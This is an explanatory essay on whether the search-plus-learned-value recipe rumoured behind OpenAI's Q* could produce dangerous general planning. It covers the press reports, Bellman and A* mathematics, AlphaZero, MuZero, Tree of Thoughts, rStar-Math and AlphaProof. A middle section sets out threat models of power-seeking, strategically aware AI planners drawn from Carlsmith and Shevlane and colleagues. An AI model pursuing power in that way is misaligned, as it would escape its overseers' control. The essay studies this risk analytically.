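# Could Q*-style search with learned value functions produce dangerous general planning?

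## The Q* reports and the argument they prompted

Q* (pronounced "Q-star") is the reported name of a research project at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. News organisations first described it in November 2023, days after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman. Their sources said that the system could solve grade-school mathematics problems and that some staff who knew of it thought it was dangerous. OpenAI has never published an account of the project, but later press reports linked it to o1, a reasoning model the company released in 2024.

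Researchers outside OpenAI most often guessed that Q* combined a language model that proposes reasoning steps, a program that searches many possible sequences of those steps, and a learned score for how promising each sequence looks. The AI laboratory DeepMind had combined similar parts in AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Some commentators concluded from this guess that a method that had mastered Go, and now seemed to be making progress in mathematics, might also produce a machine that plans strategically in the wider world. This conclusion does not depend on what OpenAI actually built, because anyone with enough computing power can try the method.

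### What the press reported

Reuters and The Information, a technology news site, both reported on Q* on 22 November 2023. The Reuters story, which RNZ carried as *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023), relied on two anonymous sources, who said several staff researchers had written to the board before Altman's dismissal to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity. One source said the new model, "given vast computing resources", could solve certain mathematical problems. It reportedly performed only at the level of grade-school students, but its success had made researchers very optimistic about its future. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify the claims about the model. Its sources also called the letter one factor in a longer list of grievances, so even by their account Q* did not fully explain the dismissal.

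The Information reported more narrowly that senior researchers had built a model that could solve mathematics problems it had not seen before. Its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo restated this claim a week later in *Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI* (2023). The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* (2023) presented the competing reports together and gave further details. Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor had reportedly built the model on earlier work by OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and a demonstration had circulated inside the company for several weeks. Sutskever had also reportedly started a project called GPT-Zero in 2021 to give a language model more time and computation for each answer.

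That last detail hints at search, because a system that searches spends extra computation on each answer, but so does a system that writes a hundred answers and keeps the best one. The "vast computing resources" in the Reuters story could equally refer to training. The reports are compatible with the popular guess about Q* but don't confirm it.

Accounts of the letter soon conflicted. In The Verge's *A recent OpenAI breakthrough on the path to AGI* (2023), a person familiar with the matter said that the board never received such a letter and that research progress played no part in the dismissal. Reuters had reported that Mira Murati, a senior executive, acknowledged the letter to employees. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that Murati had only told staff what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. Altman later called the affair "an unfortunate leak", according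 to BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q\* AI Breakthrough?*. The phrase confirms little more than that something had leaked, though BGR took it as a sign that the concerns in the letter were real.

In December 2023 a committee of OpenAI's board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine Altman's dismissal. The firm found a breakdown of trust between him and the board, and, according to OpenAI's summary of the review, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Former directors maintained that safety concerns had made the dismissal necessary, but the new board rejected this claim, according to Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024). The dispute has little bearing on what the model could do. The Verge's source denied that the board had received a letter but did not deny that a model had solved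 the problems.

The Reuters story gave a reason to be alarmed by a model that can do school arithmetic, and many readers adopted its reasoning. A language model writes by predicting the next word, and its answers to one question can vary widely, whereas a mathematical problem has a single right answer. On this view, a model that reliably finds that answer must be reasoning. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI staff reportedly warned the board about an AI breakthrough*, put the same inference more strongly, treating correct solutions as a sign of higher reasoning and possibly a first step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans at most economically valuable work.

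### Three things called Q*

The name Q* is confusing because it has at least three uses. One is the OpenAI project in the news reports. Another is a much older symbol from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial, error and reward. Q stands for the value of taking a particular action in a particular situation, and the star marks the highest achievable value, which assumes that every later choice is the best one available.

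Many observers guessed what the project involved from its name alone. Some thought it referred to Q-learning, a standard method of estimating these values, which DeepMind had used in 2013 to train a network on Atari video games. Others thought it referred to A* ("A-star"), a classic algorithm for finding the shortest path between two points, and some proposed a combination of the two.

The third use is in a paper with no connection to OpenAI, _Q*: Improving Multi-step Reasoning for LLMs with Deliberative Planning_ (2024), by Wang, Deng and colleagues at Skywork AI and Nanyang Technological University. They left an existing language model unchanged, trained a separate model to estimate how likely each possible next line of reasoning was to lead to a correct answer, and used an A*-like search to choose among the candidates. They tested the method on school mathematics, competition mathematics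 and short programming tasks. The paper shows that outsiders could build something fitting the popular description of Q*. Readers who search for "the Q* paper" will probably find it, but it is not evidence about the OpenAI project.

### The parts of the recipe

In _The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI's Q* project_ (Understanding AI, 2023), the journalist Timothy Lee used an everyday problem that can illustrate most of the relevant terms. Someone must seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables of three, with a list of who refuses to sit with whom. Lee gave the problem to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It filled three tables and got stuck. Henry, Louise and Margaret were still unseated and no two of them could sit together, but only two tables remained.

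A policy is the part of a system that proposes what to do next, usually as probabilities over the possible actions. Here it suggests which guest to place, and where. GPT-4 acted as a policy alone, making one suggestion after another without revising earlier ones.

A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from a given situation. An experienced wedding planner can make a similar judgment by looking at a half-finished seating chart and sensing trouble. GPT-4 put Grant at the third table with Ingrid, whom he had refused to sit with, and you can catch that mistake by glancing at the list. It takes foresight to see the other problem, which is that Henry, Louise and Margaret need three separate tables and only two are left for them. A good value function would score such a chart near zero. A Q-function gives the same kind of estimate for an action, such as seating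 Louise at the first table now.

Tree search means comparing branching sequences of possible future steps before choosing one. The planner imagines seating Louise at the first table, follows the consequences for a few more guests, then backs up and tries her at the second. For this wedding, a computer can check every option without guidance, since there are only about 1.4 million ways to divide fifteen people into five groups of three. A game of Go or a page of reasoning has far too many possible continuations to check them all, so the policy narrows the search to plausible steps and the value function shows which branches to abandon early.

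The search also needs a world model, which predicts the result of an action. For the seating chart this is trivial, because a guest assigned to a table is at that table. For Go, the world model is the rules of the game. Finally, a verifier checks whether a finished answer is right, which for the seating chart means going down the list of refusals. A value function, by contrast, has to evaluate the chart while most of the seats are still empty.

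Seating a real wedding is harder than solving the puzzle. Guests cancel, two cousins have quarrelled since the list was made, and the host cares more about a pleasant evening than about a chart without conflicts. The host can't check against a list whether the evening was pleasant, and predicting how fifteen people will behave is very different from moving names around on paper. Much of the disagreement about the recipe concerns whether it can go from puzzles like this one to real situations.

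AlphaGo had all the parts in a setting that suited them. Its policy network picked out promising moves, its value network estimated which side a position favoured, and the program explored thousands of simulated continuations before each move. Lee pointed out that OpenAI had already published rough counterparts for mathematics. In 2021 its researchers released 8,500 grade-school problems and a method in which a language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and a verifier selected the one it scored highest. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model thirty times larger without one. By May 2023 they had trained a verifier called a process reward model, which was closer to a value function because it scored each step and not only the final answer.

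The missing part was tree search. In May 2023, researchers at Princeton and DeepMind had introduced one version, Tree of Thoughts, which lets a language model explore branching lines of reasoning. Lee guessed that Q* combined these pieces, ideally with reinforcement learning added. The Decoder reported that experts had proposed a similar combination of tree search, process reward models and a learning algorithm like Q-learning, and that Jim Fan of Nvidia had described the details at length.

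### What would make a planner general, and dangerous

AlphaGo planned very well but was not dangerous, so planning ability alone does not make a system a threat. General planning means choosing long sequences of steps that reach a goal in unfamiliar settings, and revising them when something unexpected happens. This definition follows the entry on long-horizon planning in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for testing AI models by researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. The entry covers plans with many interdependent steps, within and across many domains. It also requires that the model adapt sensibly to obstacles or adversaries, and that its skill carry over to new settings without much trial and error. A program that needs millions of practice games before it plays well fails this last condition, however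 far ahead it plans within the game.

Shevlane and colleagues list long-horizon planning as one of nine dangerous capabilities, alongside others such as deception and cyber-offence, and expect the riskiest cases to combine several. They also distinguish what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. A model capable of great harm may have no tendency to cause it, in which case the danger lies in the people who might misuse it. Their rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned (pursuing something other than what its developers intended).

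In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a philosophical report on the case for catastrophic risk, Carlsmith (2021) identifies three properties a system would need before its planning posed a danger on that scale. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or business strategy. It has agentic planning if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It has strategic awareness if the model it plans with is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people. A strategically aware system could answer a question such as "what would happen if I had more computing power?" about as well as a person could.

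Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if its behaviour is close enough to planning that one can predict it on that basis, whether it runs a search program or some other algorithm. He describes his capability threshold as closer to necessary than sufficient for danger, and expects that some systems that meet it would not be very threatening.

A dangerous general planner, then, is a system that combines general planning, as Shevlane and colleagues define it, with what Carlsmith calls advanced capability and strategic awareness. Four cases test this definition.

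| System | Long plans | New settings and surprises | Advanced capability | Strategic awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes, within a game | Only surprises on the board | No, since chess confers little power | No |
| Theorem prover | Yes, in long proofs | New theorems under fixed rules | Possibly, in mathematical research | No |
| Route planner | Yes, across a road map | Closures and traffic only | No | No |
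| Agent running a business | Yes, over months | Yes, if it copes with new rivals, suppliers and laws | Only if it outdoes the best human managers | Yes, if it plans with an understanding of money, access and influence |

Carlsmith says that AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, does agentic planning, which is one of his three properties. He says the same of its successor, MuZero, which learned its own model of each game. He says AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. As he understands it, self-driving cars also plan, but their route planning relies on a very limited model of the world.

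The theorem prover is harder to judge, because it may reach results that no human has reached, and mathematical research can be very valuable. But it works only with formulas and rules of inference, none of which could represent a person, a budget or an off switch.

Only the business agent, of the four, could meet the whole definition, and it would not do so automatically. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request fails Carlsmith's test because it does not write the plan to advance an objective of its own. An agent that keeps a small shop in stock may meet the planning requirement and still perform far below the best human managers. The boundary is gradual, and evidence that agents can run simple businesses would not by itself show how close they are to being dangerous.

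### The argument in five premises

The argument below combines points from news stories, forum posts and interviews, because no single author set out the whole of it in 2023.

1. Search with learned values beats the language model working alone, and developers can train the gain back into the model.
2. A system can learn such values for open-ended tasks, where no rulebook defines success.
3. A system can predict the consequences of actions well enough to search over them.
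4. Success in mathematics is a sign of the general ability to plan.
5. A strong general planner is dangerous by default.

The opening premise matters mainly because of its second half, in which developers train the model on what the search found. Search alone would improve only the current answer, but training on the results gives the next search a better policy and a better value function, and the cycle can repeat. AlphaGo's successors improved this way by playing against themselves, and many observers hoped something similar would work for reasoning.

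The next two premises extend the recipe beyond games and mathematics to the open world, where a planner needs both a way to score outcomes and a way to forecast them. Either premise can fail without the other. A company knows roughly what profit is, for example, but may be unable to predict how its rivals will respond to a price cut. Scoring is the harder part for a novelist, who can foresee exactly how changing a sentence will alter the page but may have no dependable measure of whether the book is better.

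The premise about mathematics has a different role, which is to give the reported result weight as evidence. Without it, the result shows only that a model can solve school problems. A version of this premise was still in use after the Q* story. In Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, OpenAI researchers described how work on a model that won a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad could help lead to AGI. But the premise would be unnecessary if there were direct evidence that a system can learn values and predict consequences in open-ended work.

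The last premise makes the argument a warning rather than just an engineering forecast, and its contested phrase is "by default". Carlsmith hypothesizes that power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable and strategically aware planner with a faulty objective may have reason to seek it. On a weaker reading, the premise is only that such a system would be dangerous in the wrong hands, which few people dispute.

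Even if learned values turned out to be useless outside mathematics, a system might still acquire general planning without explicit search, meaning search run by a program that sits outside the network and stores branches and scores. And if capable planners did arrive, that would not show that search with learned values had produced them.

### First reactions

_Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type systems plus LLMs_ (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected Twitter comments from the most enthusiastic readers of the reports. One reader wrote that OpenAI had probably solved planning for small models, and called the result "a fundamental breakthrough that is the crux of agentic behavior". The reasoning was that predicting the next word is not enough to solve problems effectively, that a system needs to search a tree of possibilities using little computation before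 committing more to one branch, and that a very large model with this ability could plan for increasingly abstract goals. This is a fair description of why search helps. But the step to abstract goals assumes that a system will have a usable score and forecast for them, and the reports gave no evidence about either.

Another, more careful commenter in the collection also guessed that Q* involved AlphaGo-style search, but thought this kind of search made particular sense in coding and mathematics because correctness is easy to determine there.

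Senior researchers took the general direction seriously too. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued in an October 2023 interview that truly creative problem-solving requires search. He cited AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which most experts first took for a mistake. Legg said the program had rated the move as unlikely but plausible, and found its strength only by searching. Noam Brown, who had built systems that played poker and the negotiation game Diplomacy before he joined OpenAI in 2023, hoped to make such methods general. He accepted that answers might then cost a thousand times more, and asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that Q* was probably OpenAI's attempt at planning and that the company had hired Brown to work on it.

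Lee accepted much of this but still doubted that Q* was the decisive breakthrough, partly because of the training signal. AlphaGo could learn by playing against itself because the rules of Go determine the winner. To improve the same way, a language model needs its solutions checked automatically, because people can't check them at the necessary scale. In May 2023 OpenAI was still paying people to judge the steps of mathematical solutions, 800,000 steps in all. The objection is strongest for intermediate steps and for subjects without answer keys. Lee noted that final answers were easy to check automatically because the training problems came with solutions. That left room for self-improvement in mathematics even in 2023, but much less in other subjects.

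Lee's other objection, which he considered more fundamental, was that AlphaGo did not learn during a game, because its policy and value networks stayed fixed after training. A person working at a whiteboard learns from each failed attempt and gets better at guessing what to try and whether it will work. Lee thought Go was simple enough for self-play to cover the full range of situations in advance, while research by definition leads to situations nobody has met before. Tree of Thoughts made this problem worse, because the model discards what it wrote on one branch when it jumps to another. Lee mentioned a search that can merge insights from several branches as a partial remedy, but suspected that a truly general reasoner would need a new architecture. He also considered letting the model backtrack by writing more text, an approach later tried in reasoning models, but judged that it would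 not scale well.

In *About that OpenAI breakthrough* (2023), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued from the record of past announcements, including the robot hand with which OpenAI solved a Rubik's cube in 2019. That demonstration used a special cube fitted with sensors, under controlled conditions, and the company closed its robotics division a year or two later. Marcus saw the same pattern in driverless cars, where successive advances had worked in some places and not in others. This is an argument from base rates against inferring general ability from a narrow success, so it cannot show that any particular advance will fail to generalise. Marcus acknowledged that he did not know enough about Q* to judge, and called the matter an empirical question.

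Scepticism on the forums concerned both the news and the technique. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post thought Q* might well be a real system that hype had tied to a largely unrelated scandal. The commenter argued that more details should have leaked by then if Q* were so important and OpenAI had shown it around the company. That is a reasonable doubt about the letter and the dismissal, but it does not count against the technique. A LessWrong commenter objected to speculating about how Q* worked, arguing that people who believe a breakthrough is dangerous should not help the public reconstruct it. The same commenter did not believe Q* was an important step towards AGI.

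Others on LessWrong argued about whether the technique was hard. One participant expected DeepMind to do better than OpenAI at this kind of work because it had a longer record in reinforcement learning. Another replied that researchers had struggled for years to apply such methods to language models, and that published progress had been slow. Everyone already assumed that some form of search or self-play would eventually work, but nobody outside OpenAI knew how a particular version could keep improving without becoming unstable or levelling off.

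## How tree search uses a learned value function

Researchers had combined search with learned values long before the Q* reports. The mathematics starts from the older meaning of the symbol, the best achievable value of an action. If every action has a definite result, this value satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · max Q*(s′, a′)

The letter s stands for the current state, such as a board position, and a for an action the system could take in it. R(s, a) is the immediate reward for that action, and s′ is the state it leads to. The maximum is taken over every action a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive. So the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If chance affects the result, the right-hand side becomes an average over the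 possible next states.

In a puzzle that gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the last move of a solution has a value of 1, the move before it 0.9, and the one before that 0.81. A player who knew every move's exact value would not need search, since choosing the highest-valued move at each step would solve the puzzle. In practice a system has only estimates, and search can correct some of their errors by looking further ahead.

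Q-learning starts with guessed estimates, tries actions, and after each one moves the left side of the equation a little towards the right side. If the system stores a separate estimate for every state and action, and has enough experience of all of them, the estimates provably converge on the true values. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ states, too many to store in a table, so a neural network has to estimate values for states that were not in its training data. The convergence proof then no longer applies. The network is trained partly on its own estimates, and an error in the value of one state can spread to neighbouring states.

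### A* with a learned heuristic

A* finds the cheapest path to a goal. It keeps a queue of places it could explore next and always takes the one with the lowest score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of the path from the start to the point n, and h(n), the heuristic, is an estimate of the remaining cost. For example, a route planner might have two half-finished routes and use the straight-line distance to the destination as h. The first route has covered 120 km and has 80 km left in a straight line, so its score is 120 + 80 = 200. The second has covered 150 km and has 30 km left, so its score is 150 + 30 = 180, and A* extends it first. The search ends when the destination reaches the front of the queue. A* returns the shortest path as long as h never overestimates the remaining cost, which is true of straight-line distance.

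On a map, straight-line distance can serve as this heuristic, but there is no such simple measure of how many turns a scrambled cube is from its solution. Agostinelli, Shmakov and colleagues trained a network to estimate it in _A* Search Without Expansions_ (2021). They worked with costs instead of rewards, so the maximum in the Bellman equation becomes a minimum, and the Q-value of a turn equals the cost of making it plus the remaining cost from the position it produces. Adding the cost of the path so far gives f, the full score A* needs for the new position. Ordinary A* has to generate every possible next position and run the network on each, whereas a Q-function can score all the turns in a single pass.

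To measure the saving, the researchers enlarged the cube's 12 possible turns to 1,884 actions by adding every sequence of two or three turns. Their search took less than four times as long with 157 times as many actions. It was up to 129 times faster than A* with a network that scored positions one by one. With only the original 12 turns, both methods found solutions that averaged about 21.5 turns. Neither search can guarantee the shortest solution, because a learned heuristic can overestimate the number of turns remaining.

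The network trained on cubes that a program had scrambled by making up to 30 random turns from the solved position, so what it learned about states near the goal could improve its estimates for more distant ones. This works because the goal is known in advance and every turn has a predictable result. *The DeepXube Software Package for Solving Pathfinding Problems with Learned Heuristic Functions* (2026) calls A* with such a Q-function "Q* search", yet another use of the name unrelated to OpenAI.

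### How AlphaZero searches and learns

Chess and Go add an opponent, and DeepMind's programs for these games used a different method, Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go entirely by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended this approach to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, as AlphaZero. A single network serves as both its policy and its value function.

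Before each move the program runs a series of simulations, 800 of them during training, and these gradually build up a tree of positions. For every move in the tree it stores the number of times it has tried the move (n), the policy's probability for the move (P), and the average value of the positions that followed (Q). A simulation begins at the current position and works down the tree. In the selection stage it repeatedly chooses the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is:

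Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

N is the total number of visits to all the moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula adds a bonus that is larger for moves with a high probability and shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

Suppose c is 1, values run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and the search has made 16 visits from a position. Move a has a policy probability of 0.7, 12 visits and an average value of 0.55, so it scores 0.55 + 0.7 × 4/13, or about 0.765. Move b has a policy probability of 0.3, 4 visits and an average value of 0.60, so it scores 0.60 + 0.3 × 4/5, or 0.84. The search therefore explores b next, even though the policy assigned a higher probability to a.

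The simulation continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The program adds this position as a new leaf (expansion) and runs the network on it to get a value and a set of move probabilities (evaluation). Finally, it passes the value up the path and updates every count and average on the way (backup). If the new leaf is worth 0.9, b's average rises from 0.60 to (4 × 0.60 + 0.9)/5 = 0.66. On the next simulation, b scores about 0.87 and a about 0.77, so the search explores b again. If the leaf were worth only 0.1, b's average would drop to 0.50 and its score to 0.71, and the search would return to a.

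In match play, the program then makes the move with the most visits. A single overly high evaluation can raise a move's average sharply, but the move collects many visits only if it keeps scoring well as the search goes deeper. During training, the program instead chooses a move at random in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied.

Silver and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's search tolerates errors in the value function better than conventional chess search does. A conventional program assumes the best play by both sides, so its search tends to carry the largest evaluation errors back to the current position. AlphaZero averages the evaluations of many positions, so errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. Averaging cannot remove an error that all the positions share, so the value function still has to be accurate on average.

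The search results then become training data. For each position in a finished game, the program has recorded the share of visits that each move received (π) and the eventual result (z), which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network to reduce:

(z − v)² − π · log p

The squared term in the training loss measures how far the predicted value v was from the actual result. A second term shrinks as the policy's probabilities p approach the search's visit shares. If the policy gave two moves probabilities of 70% and 30%, but the search split its visits 40% to 60%, training pushes the policy towards 40% and 60%. The loss also includes a small penalty that keeps the network's weights from growing too large.

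The next search then uses the improved network, which is the cycle behind the first premise. In AlphaZero, the game's result z corrects the network's predictions, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the network predicted. The program started from random play and overtook Stockfish, then a champion chess program, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. It lost none of the games in a 100-game match against Stockfish, although it examined only about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

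AlphaZero's developers used almost the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is therefore evidence for a general learning method, but not for the general player that the alarming reading of Q* requires.

### What MuZero changed

AlphaZero used the exact rules of the game throughout its search to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced MuZero, which replaced these rules with a learned world model. MuZero turns its observations into a hidden state, a set of numbers inside the network. One learned function predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward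 for any imagined action, and another computes a policy and a value from the hidden state.

During training, the hidden state only has to support correct predictions of rewards, values and policies up to five steps ahead, so it need not resemble a board and can leave out details that don't affect the choice of action. The search changed little. It kept the selection, expansion and backup steps, but the constant c became a factor that grows slowly with the number of visits, and the program rescaled its values because video-game scores have no fixed range.

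MuZero matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi and set a new record across 57 Atari video games. Extra search helped far more in Go than in Atari. In Go, searching with the learned model matched searching with a perfect one, even when searches were about a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, performance rose only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there and looking further ahead helps little when predictions get worse with each step.

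In Atari, search mattered more as a source of training data. In an experiment on Ms. Pac-Man, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the search-based method with Q-learning while keeping network size and the amount of training constant. The system learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. MuZero could even learn an effective policy with six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions. These results support the claim that developers can train a model to retain the gains from search, at least where a game supplies the score. However, MuZero modeled each action as having one definite result, and the researchers left chance events to later work.

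### From board positions to lines of text

The same scheme works for language with its symbols redefined. The state is the question plus the reasoning so far, and an action is the next reasoning step, perhaps a line or a paragraph. The language model is the policy. The world model is trivial because each step is simply added to the existing text. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

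A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, but almost any sentence could be the next step of an argument, so the program considers only a few candidates that the model proposes. It also needs a way to judge partial solutions.

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used the language model itself to evaluate partial solutions. In one task, the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. From 4, 9, 10 and 13, for example, the player can calculate 13 − 9 = 4, then 10 − 4 = 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24. GPT-4 proposed equations and rated whether the remaining numbers could still make 24, choosing "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program collected three ratings for each candidate and kept the five best at every step.

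GPT-4 solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games when it wrote out its reasoning once from start to finish, and 74% with the search. The search still solved 45% when it kept only the best candidate at each step. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning reached 49% when it was given 100 attempts per game and a game counted as solved if any attempt was right. The full search did better because it could abandon a bad beginning. About 60% of the ordinary attempts had already failed after the first equation.

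Tree of Thoughts had no value function in the strict sense, because GPT-4 was prompted to give ratings rather than trained on the task to produce them. This made the method easy to apply to other problems. For a creative-writing task, the model compared several plans and voted for the most promising. But nothing was trained during the search, so the next search started with the same policy and evaluator. Partial solutions in the Game of 24 were also unusually easy to rate, because a few trial calculations often show whether three numbers can reach the target.

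### Training a model to judge each step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared OpenAI's process reward model, which was trained on feedback for every step, with one trained only on whether final answers were right. The process reward model was better at identifying correct solutions. When it was used to choose among complete solutions, the chosen solution was correct for 78% of a sample from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The experiment did not use tree search, but the same kind of learned score can guide a search before a solution is complete.

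But a correct step is not always a promising one. In the Game of 24 example, 4 + 9 = 13 is correct, but it leaves 10, 13 and 13, which cannot make 24. A check for correctness would pass this step, while a value function should score it near zero. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to estimate directly how promising a step is. A program takes an unfinished solution, has the language model complete it many times, and calculates the share of completions that reach the right answer. If six out of eight succeed, the step's value is 0.75. The method requires an answer key, but no person has to read the steps.

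That figure still depends on how well this particular model finishes what it has started. The Bellman equation defines Q* by the best possible continuation, and Wang and colleagues tried to estimate that higher value in the 2024 paper that shares the name. They described three ways to do it:

- The program can apply the Bellman equation repeatedly to a stored collection of the model's solutions, using each round of estimates to train the next.
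- It can complete a solution many times from a given step and keep the best result, instead of the average.
- It can ask a stronger model, such as GPT-4, to finish the solution and record whether the answer is right.

The paper reports that keeping the best completion was the most effective and robust method. The method's weakness is that a step with one success in eight attempts can receive the same label as a step with six, even if the single success was a lucky recovery from a mistake. The label fits the definition of Q* because it describes what could follow from the step, but it doesn't show how often the model will succeed.

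Wang and colleagues then searched using the A* formula with the signs reversed, so that a higher score was better. In their version, g combined the scores for the steps already written, and h was the highest estimated Q-value among six candidates for the next step. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by the language model alone, with the Q-value model choosing among complete answers, and with the search added. All the language models were small by current standards, with about seven billion parameters.

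| Test | Language model | Alone | Choosing among complete answers | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama-2 | 65.2 | 74.5 | 78.8 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | Llama-2, with different extra training | 41.9 | 46.8 | 49.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | DeepSeek-Math | 50.8 | 54.3 | 55.4 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | CodeQwen1.5 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 77.0 |

Search scored highest in every row, but in mathematics the learned score accounts for more of the gain than the tree does. On the grade-school problems, using the learned score to choose among complete answers added 9.3 points, and searching added another 4.3. Some of those 4.3 points may come from the extra computation used to propose six candidates at every step. Adding a process reward model raised the grade-school result to 80.8%. In programming, the search also used a penalty for malformed code,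 so that comparison isolates the effect of search less well.

The researchers set g to zero on MATH because the data behind their process reward model included problems from the test. The search followed h alone, so it was no longer A* in the usual sense. They also used the Q-values to train the language model by reinforcement learning, which raised its score on the grade-school problems only from 65.2% to 67.6%. Most of the improvement disappeared when the model had to answer without a verifier or a search. The paper gives much stronger support to the first half of the opening premise, that search with learned values beats the model alone, than to the second half.

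### Closing the loop in mathematics

*rStar-Math*, a January 2025 preprint by Guan, Zhang and colleagues, makes a stronger case for the second half. Like AlphaZero, the system trained both a policy and a value function, using data from each round of search to train the models for the next. One small language model proposed steps and another scored them, while Monte Carlo tree search explored the alternatives. Each step contained an explanation in words and a piece of Python code, and the system ran the code and discarded steps that failed.

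The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the training used 747,000 mathematics problems and four rounds of this cycle, with millions of solutions the system had generated. Guan and colleagues reported that a seven-billion-parameter model rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, 4.5 points above o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's o1. A model about half that size rose from 41.4% to 86.4%. On the AIME, an invitational exam used in selecting the United States olympiad team, the system solved 53.3%, or about 8 of 15 problems, which would place it among the top 20% of the high-school students who compete.

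These gains come from both better training and search at the time of answering, so they do not show how well the trained policy would do by itself. A step can also be wrong even when its code runs without an error, because the program may calculate the wrong quantity. The answer keys had to catch those mistakes. Still, rStar-Math is a working example of the cycle many observers hoped for in 2023, and it did not depend on copying solutions from a stronger model. The method kept working for four rounds, which partly answers the doubts about stability raised on the forums but is little evidence that improvement would continue for many more.

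Formal proof offers a stricter check. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a kind of computer program, and software accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applied AlphaZero's approach to proofs in Lean. The state is the set of statements that remain to be proved, and an action is a step that proves one of them or breaks it into simpler ones. A language model proposes steps, Lean rejects invalid ones and computes the state that results from each valid one, and successful proofs become training data.

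At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, and a companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, enough for a silver medal and one point short of gold. Unlike the contestants, the programs had experts translate the problems into Lean by hand, and they took up to three days on some problems, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Nobody disputed that the proofs were valid. A poor value estimate can send such a system down the wrong branch for hours, but Lean will still reject a false proof.

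### What the successful systems share

The cube solver, AlphaZero and AlphaProof all worked with exact rules. A turn of the cube or a step in Lean has one result, which a program can calculate without error however many steps it looks ahead. MuZero had to learn a substitute for the rules, but it learned from 20 billion frames of Atari games, which behave the same way every time. In the language systems, the search only had to predict the text that would result from adding another line.

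These systems could also undo any step. When the search in the Game of 24 tries 4 + 9 and reaches a dead end, it returns to the original four numbers and has lost only a little computing time. AlphaZero simulates sacrificing its queen thousands of times before it makes a real move. If steps couldn't be undone, every mistaken branch would have consequences, and a search could no longer compensate for a weak value function by trying more alternatives.

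Finally, success could be checked without relying on the value function. The rules of chess determine who wins, and a mathematics benchmark has an answer key. Wang and colleagues needed the answer key only to train their Q-values, so their search could then run on new problems without it. However, the learned values were reliable only to the extent that the training problems resembled the new ones.

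More recent work has applied the method to less tidy tasks while keeping most of these conditions. In *SYMPHONY*, Zhu, Tang and Yue (2026) used Monte Carlo tree search to answer questions that require several facts, shop on a simulated website and write code. They drew candidate steps from several language models because a single model often proposes near-copies of the same step, which gives the search little to choose between. In the earlier results they collected for the question-answering task, ordinary step-by-step reasoning matched the reference answer 34% of the time, Tree of Thoughts 55%, and a version of Monte Carlo tree search with outside feedback 71%. Search can evidently help beyond mathematics, but every question in this test still had a reference answer.

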